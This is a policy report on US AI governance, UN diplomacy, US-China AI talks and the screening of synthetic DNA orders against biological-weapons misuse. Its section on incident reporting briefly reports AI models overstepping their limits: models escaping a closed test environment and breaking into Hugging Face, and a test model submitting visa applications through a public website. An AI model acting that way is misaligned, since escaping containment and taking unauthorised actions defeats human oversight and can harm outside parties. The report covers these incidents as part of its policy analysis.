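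If the developer refused, Order 14409 would give officials no way to stop the release. The order tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but this applies after a crime and concerns the user, not the developer. The same source observed that the wish to please Washington would not apply to a Chinese developer.

#### Mandatory incident reports without penalties

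The administration has become more demanding since July, when OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. The White House task force then announced that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents.

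The task force described AI incident reporting as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). But the task force's statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

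In November, the task force discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The law that supports sharing information about cyber threats was due to expire the following month. These efforts mostly concern hacking and models that act without permission. It is less clear that a company would have to report a user who got help with a biological weapon from a model that was working normally.

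#### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

The government's most forceful intervention came in June 2026, when it restricted foreign users' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to *The Captured Exception*, a personal blog post by harmoniousdiscourse, the demand came in a letter about ten days after Order 14409. Anthropic replied that it could not realistically check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide.

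The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, but it names no statute authorizing the demand. The most likely basis is export control law, which typically includes limits based on nationality and allows the Commerce Department to inform a company by letter that a product needs an export license. This is an inference, and it is unclear how far such law covers people who use a model over the internet without receiving a copy.

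The restriction ended too soon to become a lasting rule or to test the government's authority. But it showed that officials can take a commercial model off the market within days if the developer complies. Conner's title refers to a "de facto" licensing system, which fits this episode better than it fits the text of the order.

However, the June action is a poor precedent for guarding against biological weapons. Export controls restrict foreign access, but a dangerous model is just as dangerous when an American uses it. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users, and a company with better identity checks could have kept selling to them. The same approach also would not work on an open-weight model after its release.

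If officials improvise, a developer that expects a sudden shutdown may be slower to share worrying results, which would weaken the voluntary testing that gives the government early warning. But the possibility of a shutdown also gives companies a reason to take official concerns seriously. A published standard, with a known decision-maker and a right of appeal, would keep much of that pressure while making officials' decisions easier to predict.

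### Proposals in Congress

Only Congress can securely create a power to refuse a model's release. American courts expect clear authorization from lawmakers before an agency takes on a major new regulatory role, so a licensing system based on older, general laws would be vulnerable in court. A new statute could also be challenged under the First Amendment, because some of a model's code and output may count as protected speech. The challenge would not necessarily succeed, but lawmakers would need to limit the grounds for refusing a release and provide for prompt court review.

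The proposals so far differ in what they would test and whether a bad result would have consequences:

| Proposal | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of advanced models take part in an Energy Department testing program before deployment | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; not law |
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356 | Evaluation of certain AI systems before deployment | Introduced in the House in 2025; not law |
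| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Transparency and assessment frameworks, and security testing of frontier models | Discussion draft as of July 2026 |

The first, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes closest to addressing weapons misuse. A company that deployed an advanced model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. As introduced, though, the bill requires only participation before deployment, so a developer could comply, receive an alarming result and still release the model.

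H.R. 6356 is mainly about discrimination, so its evaluations would do little to measure biological risk. The Congressional Research Service lists it and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as examples of a more mandatory approach. In July 2026, the Service still presented federal testing requirements as an option Congress might consider. Like the DNA-screening bills, both proposals will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends.

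Supporters of mandatory testing can point out that Order 14409 lets developers opt out, does not cover biology and could be revoked by a new president. The administration's main argument against mandatory testing is that burdensome rules would slow American companies while their Chinese competitors carried on. That argument is stronger against long reviews of every model than against a short review of the few most capable ones. The largest American developers have already agreed in principle to a short review of this kind.

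A harder problem in writing any bill is deciding which test results should stop a release. Lawmakers could let an agency set the threshold, but the agency would need a test that reliably distinguishes a dangerous model from one that merely contains a lot of biological knowledge. NIST's guidance on measuring that difference is still a draft.

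## What has the United States done about Chinese influence and UN rules on AI?

Since July 2025, American officials have rejected UN governance of AI, voted against a UN scientific panel on AI and withdrawn from several international bodies. They have also agreed to talk directly with China about AI risks. They have objected to general rules on AI but said little about a narrower duty to stop people from using AI to make weapons.

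### Is the complaint about international bodies fair?

The Action Plan's two complaints are about burdensome or vague rules and Chinese influence on surveillance standards. According to Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, the rules apparently annoyed the plan's drafters more. Views on such rules depend largely on politics, but the claim about Chinese influence can be compared with how standards bodies work.

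The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency. Governments and companies submit proposals to its study groups, which usually decide by consensus. The resulting standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. A company that can afford to send engineers to every meeting may gain a lot of influence, and it benefits if the final standard matches what it already sells. According to its secretary-general, the ITU has published more than 150 standards related to AI.

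The complaint is partly true. In 2019, the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as national policy. But many proposals never become standards, and those that do would not require anyone to buy Chinese cameras.

Exports have probably given China more influence than committee work. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) says that Beijing long preferred selling infrastructure to arguing about norms. Chinese companies have sold 5G networks and facial recognition systems on several continents, often more cheaply than Western competitors. Internet shutdowns and content blocking have also spread, including to democracies such as India and Indonesia, but Basu attributes this mainly to domestic politics rather than imitation of China.

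China does not run the ITU either. The agency's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is an American who defeated a former Russian telecommunications minister in the 2022 election. Mok suggests that China may feel confident enough to back a candidate from a developing country against her.

Influence in a standards body could matter for biosecurity, though the Plan does not make that argument. Surveillance standards have no direct connection with weapons misuse, but the International Organization for Standardization has issued guidance on how DNA suppliers should check their customers.

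### What does China propose?

Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan has 13 points and treats the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance. In it, China promises to share technology with developing countries, supports AI standards under the ITU, and calls for a "widely recognized safety governance framework", as quoted by Just Security. Mok calls the document a charm offensive and points out that China's strategy for winning the AI competition is set out in separate domestic plans.

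The UN suits China because governments make the decisions there, whereas companies and civil society groups have more say in the bodies that manage the internet. Basu believes Beijing wants international rules to reflect its preference for state control and increasingly thinks it can control the UN. China has had some success there. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity. The United States did not force a vote, so the resolution passed by consensus. China and Zambia also chair a group of 80 countries and UN entities that promotes this work.

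Li also proposed a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai.

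Eight more countries joined soon afterward, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy. Fudan University (2026) lists Vietnam, Iran, Togo and Georgia among the countries that signed on 31 July.

WAICO has grown faster than some observers expected. In May 2026, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions that Beijing proposed. By August, 37 countries, about a fifth of the UN's members, had backed WAICO. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The organization was still settling its leadership and internal rules. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions with friendly governments before UN negotiations begin.

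### What have the two governments said about weapons?

South Korea convened a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine-made transcript of the meeting, records several warnings about weapons. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Council that AI could make it easier to develop chemical and biological weapons. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, made a similar point. Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "must never lower barriers to acquiring or using prohibited weapons".

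China's representative, Ma Zhaoxu, asked the Council to pay attention to the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks, and to promote a joint response. This is close to the concern behind Resolution 1540, but Ma did not mention biological weapons or propose a binding duty. Most of the speech was about development, military AI and opposition to technology barriers.

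Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke next and did not mention terrorists. He warned that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and strengthen political control, but dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. The speech gave a misleading picture of American concerns. The Action Plan warns that AI could help people obtain harmful pathogens, and the day before the speech, President Trump had proposed using AI to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

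### How the American position at the UN hardened

The administration did not oppose the UN's new AI bodies at first. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States could have demanded a vote and opposed the resolution, as it did at the same meeting with an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, on which it cast the only vote against.

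A month later, the United States took a much firmer position. Kratsios told the Security Council that it rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance", a statement also quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* describes a change from the earlier American tone. In October, an American diplomat repeated the policy in the General Assembly's disarmament committee and called UN control of AI "counterproductive", according to the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025).

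| Date | Forum | American action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly | No request for a vote on creating the panel and dialogue | Adopted by consensus |
| 24 September 2025 | Security Council | Rejected centralized control and global governance of AI | Debate only |
| 27 October 2025 | General Assembly's disarmament committee | Called UN efforts to control AI counterproductive | Statement only |
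| 12 February 2026 | General Assembly | Requested a vote on the panel's members and voted no | Approved, 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| 20 February 2026 | AI summit in New Delhi | Repeated the rejection of global governance | Speech only |

The February 2026 vote was on appointing the panel's 40 members. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee. The remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technology.

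The US objection was strong given how little power the panel has. The panel will review existing research and publish an annual report, while the dialogue gives governments a place to discuss policy. Neither can regulate a company or require anything of a state. However, scientific reports often inform later rules, so a government that opposes those rules may reasonably want to object early. Britain instead supported the panel, then asked its members to publish their procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements.

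Eight days later, Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the speech came before an expected statement by the summit's leaders.

### Which bodies has Washington left?

On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations. Basu names two that matter for digital policy: the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity. The administration had already announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, which has a recommendation on AI ethics.

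None of the six bodies that the Action Plan named was on the January list. The administration followed the Plan's advice to work from within the ITU, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio endorsed Bogdan-Martin for a second term about a year before the election. Mok takes the endorsement as evidence that even an administration hostile to the UN sees the ITU as important in the AI race. It is also the clearest public example of American diplomacy in standards bodies since the Plan, though much of that work happens in technical meetings that get little coverage.

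The withdrawals have little direct effect on weapons control, because neither of the two digital bodies regulates weapons. The loss of staff may matter more. According to Basu, budget and personnel cuts have severely weakened the State Department's cyber diplomacy, and civil society groups that it funded to counter Chinese proposals also have less money. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* called the Plan's aim of countering China in international bodies "a good and welcome inclusion". But that aim requires staff to read Chinese drafts and attend the meetings to argue against them.

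### What have the United States and China agreed to discuss?

The United States rejected UN governance of AI but reopened direct talks with China. The two governments had last held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Later that year, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks then stopped for two years, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

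Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The following week, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue. When Trump was asked in an interview whether they had agreed on guardrails, he said only that they had talked about it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

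On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York as part of broader trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

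On 26 September, the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue due to meet in November (Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Xinhua, China's official news agency, still wrote "artificial intelligence" (*Urgent*, 2026).

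In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). These assessments could include tests for biological risk. A week later, the talks had not yet taken place. Neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

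These gaps matter for weapons misuse. Suppose a Chinese company learned that its open-weight model gave novices substantial help with dangerous biology. It is unclear whether this would count as an incident before anyone had tried to cause harm. Even if Beijing sent a warning, people around the world might already have copies of the model. A late warning would still be useful because American officials could alert DNA suppliers and investigators, but it would not replace a duty to test the model before release.

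MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend modest talks in which the two countries exchange technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI. The talks would exclude export controls and policy on open models, and would not seek anything like an arms-control agreement. Each side would send technical experts along with senior officials. This seems a sensible way to begin. There may be enough shared interest to make progress on biology. Hass and Edelman (2026), in *From Geneva*, draw on seven years of unofficial US-China meetings and count AI-enabled biological risks among the two countries' common concerns.

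Leaving open models off the agenda has a cost, though, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones.

### Does American absence weaken China or help it?

Supporters of the administration's policy see UN governance as a threat to American independence and innovation. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praises Kratsios for telling the UN that it would not dictate American policy. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* welcomes the plan for treating freedom to innovate as the way to win. On this view, taking part in UN governance would legitimize a process in which China can rely on many friendly votes. American companies would face pressure to follow its rules, while outsiders would struggle to check whether Chinese companies complied.

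By refusing to take part, the United States limits what the UN can achieve. A general agreement on AI that excluded the United States would not cover the developers of the most capable models, so other governments have a strong reason to accommodate American objections. This is the best argument for staying out, but it works only while American developers lead and if the United States tells other governments what it would accept.

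Critics reply that American absence gives China more room to write the rules. Basu argues that American withdrawals let Beijing weaken liberal norms in the developing world, and Mok writes that China wants to fill the gap they leave. Events support part of this argument. The American vote against the UN panel did not stop it, and Newsday reports that America's European allies voted in favor. WAICO also went ahead without the United States. Neither body needed American consent, so American opposition did not deny China a venue.

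The main thing the United States has lost is its own influence over the drafting, which does not mean that China now controls it. Basu acknowledges that developing countries use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars but want to keep their options open, and that many see value in human rights safeguards. European governments, Britain and South Korea are still in UN discussions and share many American concerns.

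The forum also makes a large difference. The United States has only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly, but as a permanent member of the Security Council it has a veto, so China could not impose a binding Council resolution on it. A state that fears being outvoted therefore has less to fear from a counterpart to Resolution 1540 than from general AI rules made by the Assembly. In the September 2025 debate, however, Russia's representative questioned whether AI in general fell within the Council's mandate and complained that Western states had too many seats.

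### Would Washington also oppose a narrow duty on weapons?

The American statements do not rule out a binding international rule. Kratsios objected to centralized control and praised "the independence and sovereignty of nations", but Resolution 1540, which the United States helped draft, creates no central regulator. In February 2026, the American delegate asked the UN to concentrate on its "core missions", the first of which was international peace and security. Keeping biological weapons away from terrorists fits that mission better than most of the UN's work on AI.

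The October 2025 statement contains a similar distinction. After calling UN control of AI counterproductive, the diplomat said that compliance with nonproliferation and disarmament agreements "remains essential" and asked all members to hold violators accountable. The speakers did not discuss a duty limited to AI-assisted weapons in any of these speeches, so the distinction is an inference and does not amount to a promise to support such a duty.

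There are also reasons to expect resistance. The October statement rejected efforts to control AI "through the UN or other global bodies" and made no exception for weapons. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* links the American position to doubts that AI poses large-scale risks serious enough to justify international rules. Officials with these doubts may suspect that a narrow duty would lead to broader ones.

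Whether the United States would accept a binding international duty would depend largely on what it required. A rule requiring states to punish people who use AI to make biological weapons would add little to Resolution 1540, and the United States could accept it without changing its policy. A duty to screen all DNA orders would be harder to accept, because current American rules do not cover private buyers and Congress would have to pass a law such as S. 3741. The administration would be unlikely to accept a duty to test frontier models before release, because its domestic policy leaves testing voluntary.

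China has not had to make these choices either. Ma called for a joint response but did not say what governments should be required to do. A rule on model testing would apply to the open-weight models that Chinese companies release.

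## How far do American rules and allied agreements reach abroad?

American screening rules can change the behavior of foreign DNA suppliers that want customers with US federal grants, but they have little effect on other foreign suppliers. Other governments are working on their own screening laws, mostly for domestic reasons. AI testing gives the US less influence abroad, because allied institutes can examine a Chinese open-weight model but nobody can recall it after its release.

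A government can affect conduct abroad in four ways without a treaty. It can set conditions for selling to its own buyers, which affect only the foreign companies that want those sales. A company that sells in many countries may then apply the strictest rule everywhere, because one procedure is simpler than several. A government can also use export controls to block or license goods, but only those that leave its territory. Finally, it can agree with allied governments to adopt similar rules or test products together, though such agreements affect only the governments that join.

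### The market-access argument

Hopkins and Ishan Mehta argue that the United States can spread screening abroad without a treaty, because suppliers in any country would have to meet American requirements to sell to American customers. Buyers in the United States account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and North America as a whole for 40% to 55%. Hopkins and Mehta estimate that domestic regulation could therefore reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders.

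If American rules followed the international technical standard for screening, one certificate could satisfy several governments. Trade agreements could then commit countries to recognize each other's certificates.

There is some evidence that the mechanism works. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a German supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants under the 2024 framework. This is only one case, but it suggests that even a rule based on suppliers' own statements can influence a foreign company. The Washington Examiner article predicts that the same incentive will work on Chinese suppliers.

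However, the estimate of half of global orders assumes a rule that covers the whole American market, while the 2026 policy covers only buyers with federal life-science funding. Hopkins and Mehta cite an estimate that the government funds about 75% of American life-science research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts the share of human-pathogen research without federal funding at about 25%.

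If DNA purchases followed the same pattern, the policy would apply to three quarters of the American share, or about 23% to 30% of world purchases. The true figure is probably lower, because pharmaceutical companies and contract manufacturers buy a lot of DNA and many have no federal grants. The market shares come from a commercial market report and depend on which products it counts.

Partial coverage may also reduce risk less than proportionally. The IFP guide includes a model of an attacker who looks for a supplier, may be deterred or caught, and may try again. In this model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing. Protection improves quickly only when more than 50% to 60% of suppliers screen. The model counts suppliers rather than purchases, so its results are not directly comparable with the market shares. The guide was written by people who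 work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects. Still, the model suggests that a rule with limited reach could leave most of the risk in place.

### What a supplier gains by ignoring the rule

Suppliers in any country can ignore the American policy if they have no customers on US federal grants. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) notes that some companies in the United States also skip screening to save money.

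Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, list lower prices, faster delivery and less paperwork as the commercial advantages of doing little or no screening. The IFP guide puts a typical order for a whole gene at $70 to $210. A manual customer check, which cost $14.04 in the study by Acelas and colleagues, would add 7% to 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order. The AI-assisted check, at $1.18, would add less than 2%.

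A foreign supplier has a financial reason to qualify if its profit from buyers with US federal funding exceeds the cost of screening. Suppose a company sells $10 million of DNA a year at a 20% profit margin, and screening every order and customer would cost 2% of sales, or $200,000. It would break even if federally funded buyers spent $1 million a year, because its profit on those sales would also be $200,000. If they spent less, the company would do better to give them up. If screening cost half as much, the break-even point would fall to $500,000 in sales. Cheaper customer checks might therefore increase adoption abroad as much as a stricter American rule would.

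The company could also screen only the orders from its federally funded buyers. Apart from fixed costs, it would then pay $20,000 to keep $200,000 in profit, so qualifying would make sense even with very few such buyers. NTI points out that the policy does not require screening of other customers, so many foreign suppliers could qualify without changing how they handle most of their orders.

Estimates of how much screening happens now depend on whether one counts suppliers or capacity. Zakaria and colleagues cite a global map of more than 700 DNA suppliers, made by IBBIS, a Geneva organization that promotes screening. Outsiders can identify a screening process at 69 of them. That figure understates the practice, because a company can screen without advertising it. Large companies are also more likely to screen. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium represent most of the world's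 gene synthesis capacity, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). But capacity is a poor measure of safety, because an attacker needs only one willing supplier.

The market-access approach also conflicts with another way of deterring attackers. The IFP guide argues that would-be attackers are more likely to give up if they cannot tell which companies screen, so it advises against publishing lists of those that do. But American buyers need the government's public list of Adherent Suppliers to know where they may buy. A national law avoids this problem because everyone who sells in the country must screen, so no list is needed. This is a reason to treat the funding condition as a step toward such a law.

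A foreign supplier also needs somewhere to report a suspicious order. Zakaria and colleagues point out that a company in a country without screening rules has no clear authority to contact. The American policy names federal authorities such as the FBI, but a foreign company may be unwilling to send its customers' details to another country's police, and its own country's privacy law may forbid it. Hopkins and Mehta hope that market incentives will reduce the need for diplomacy, but they acknowledge that mistrust between the United States and China already makes it harder to share information about suspicious customers.

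### Screening rules in other countries

As of December 2026, the main foreign and international rules on screening are voluntary, unfinished or too general to require it:

| Rule | Date | Legal force | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK screening guidance | 8 October 2024 | Voluntary; ministers were considering a law in August 2026 | Britain's own biosecurity strategy |
| ISO 20688-2 | 2024 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Negotiation in an international standards body |
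| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Committee version, October 2025 | Not yet law; would be binding | Domestic reform of gene-technology rules |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed 16 December 2025 | Not yet law; would be binding | Concern about differing national rules |
| China's Biosecurity Law | In force since 15 April 2021 | Binding, but has no specific duty to screen DNA orders | Domestic biosecurity policy |

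The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country. It follows from a commitment in the 2023 Biological Security Strategy. The minister Lord Vallance still described it as voluntary in a February 2026 written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026).

By August, UK ministers were considering new biological weapons legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). One option was to amend existing laws to require companies to check that their customers were legitimate and to report to the authorities. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already estimated that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent.

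The EU's Biotech Act would go furthest. As Hopkins and Mehta describe it, every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU would have to screen. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and penalties could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. *EU Biotech Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, adds that the rules would cover benchtop synthesizers and create an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology. Hopkins and Mehta expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

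The European Commission's reasons for its proposal are mainly about the EU's internal problems and have little to do with US policy. In the proposal, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission refers to "divergent or absent national rules" on screening dangerous products. Different rules in each member state would create a security gap and a barrier to trade within the EU.

New Zealand's proposed screening duty is part of a larger gene technology bill, which would require government approval of suppliers and create offenses for those that do not comply. The bill had stalled by early 2026 because of disagreement over genetically modified organisms. A screening rule attached to a broader reform can therefore stall for reasons unrelated to screening.

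Hopkins and Mehta call China the largest market without national guidance on screening. Its largest suppliers nevertheless belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and attest to following the consortium's protocol. China's Biosecurity Law requires buyers to register purchases of certain listed equipment and biological agents, and bars individuals from buying them. These rules help the authorities trace dangerous items, but they do not create a general duty for DNA suppliers to check each sequence.

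ISO 20688-2 was the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening DNA orders. Neither the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) nor its members can force a company to follow it. It is mainly useful as a common text that laws, grants and contracts can cite. American experts take part in the committee responsible for it through a national group that NIST administers, so the United States had some influence on the standard but did not dictate it.

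Little evidence suggests that American pressure produced any of these rules, and American example probably mattered more. Hopkins and Mehta note that the British guidance resembles the US health department's 2023 guidance, and they credit informal contacts among officials for New Zealand's early interest. The German supplier is a clearer case of market pressure, but it changed its practice without any government changing its law.

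Other governments could also influence American companies by setting conditions for access to their markets. Lawyers call this the "Brussels effect" when companies around the world adopt EU rules to keep European customers. Under the EU's proposed Biotech Act, an American supplier that sold DNA in the EU would have to screen its private customers there, which American rules do not require at home. If the proposal passes before Congress legislates, some American suppliers may face their broadest screening duty under EU law.

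Suppliers in countries with no such plans need other reasons to screen. IBBIS offers free screening software, hosted in Switzerland so that it does not appear to belong to any one national system. But *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which describes the software, concludes that companies need further incentives, particularly outside the United States. Zakaria and colleagues recommend starting with simple sequence and customer checks and adding stricter ones later. They warn that smaller suppliers may not take part if governments demand the most advanced practice from the start.

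### Export controls

Export controls apply to the seller. The main international forum for controlling biological exports is the Australia Group, an informal arrangement founded in 1985 whose members are 42 countries and the European Union. Members agree on lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment that companies should not export without a license. The lists include genetic material from certain dangerous organisms and automated synthesizers that can make long genetic sequences accurately.

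Membership is a political commitment and is not legally binding. Each government writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. An exporter in a member country therefore faces a binding rule with penalties, even though its government has signed no treaty on the subject. China and Russia are not members, but both have their own export controls.

Resolution 1540 requires all states, including those outside the Australia Group, to control "related materials". When the group lists a type of synthesizer, it probably strengthens the argument that the machine counts as such material.

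Export controls leave large gaps for synthetic DNA. They do not apply when the buyer and the supplier are in the same country. They also rely on lists of known organisms and products, as Hopkins and Mehta point out, so a newly designed sequence may not match any entry. A company may face one list for exports and another for screening. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) recommends harmonizing export and screening controls.

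Benchtop synthesizers are even harder to control, because an export license covers the sale of the machine and not each later use. The American policy fills part of this gap by requiring new machines to block unauthorized jobs, but only for buyers with federal funding. *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* (Arms Control Association, 2025) judged both national and international rules on these machines inadequate.

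Enforcement is another weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes controls on DNA synthesis and exports as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but finds that governments lack the information and staff to keep up with the technology.

China plans to expand its own export controls by adding 40 products from the AI, biotechnology and solar industries to a list that requires registration before export, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. Registration would show Beijing what leaves the country, but it would not check whether a foreign customer has a legitimate purpose.

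American export law has even less effect on open-weight AI models, because it generally does not apply to software that a developer has published for anyone to use. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required export licenses for the most capable closed models but exempted open-weight ones. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would rescind the rule. The rule would not have stopped an American company from releasing a model for download, and it did not cover models that Chinese companies develop themselves.

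### What the network of AI institutes has agreed

Ten governments and institutions launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

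The network's founding statement commits members to work together on research, testing methods and common guidance, and to help countries with less expertise take part. It does not require any member to test a particular model, share a result or delay a release. China, one of the two countries that produce most of the leading models, was not a founding member, so the agreement does not cover it.

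Members have held joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models and compare their methods. The early exercises covered general knowledge, performance in different languages, and AI agents, including their cyber skills. Comparing methods matters because two institutes can get different scores from the same model if they phrase questions differently or allow it more attempts, and governments need to agree on how to measure a capability before they can agree on a limit. But the early exercises did not measure how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

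The partnership between CAISI and its British counterpart goes further and includes early access to models and joint tests. But it is fragile, because no agreement stopped the White House when it asked American companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from British testers.

### When a foreign company releases a dangerous open-weight model

Suppose a Chinese company plans to release an open-weight model that could greatly help a novice with dangerous biology. Allied institutes may be able to test the model before its weights are released if the company first offers it as an online service, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. But Kimi K3's weights were due little more than a week after its launch, which is too little time to study properly whether a model helps people with laboratory work.

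After a company releases a model, evaluators no longer need the company's cooperation. They can test what the model can do without its safeguards as often as they like. They can also warn government agencies and businesses not to use it, and tell DNA suppliers and investigators what kinds of misuse to expect.

Tests of American models can give an earlier warning. If an American model became dangerous in biology, governments might have about eight months before a downloadable Chinese model caught up, based on CAISI's spring 2026 estimate of the overall gap. They might have less time, because the gap in scientific knowledge looks smaller. The 2026 screening policy alone takes about eleven months to phase in, so governments that waited for a worrying test result before strengthening their defenses would probably be too late.

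The best available experiment is also becoming outdated quickly. According to the IFP guide, the research organization Active Site recruited 153 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work and gave a randomly chosen group access to AI models from mid-2025. That group did not perform substantially better on the full set of tasks, but it did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. The guide, written by employees of an organization that helped fund the trial, predicts that later models will show a clearer effect. People can already download considerably stronger models than those in the trial, including GLM-5.2.

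Testing a model cannot undo its release once people have copied it. Users can also modify their copies, so test results for the original may not hold for later versions. A hosting website could remove the files at a government's request, which would make the model harder to find, but existing copies would remain.

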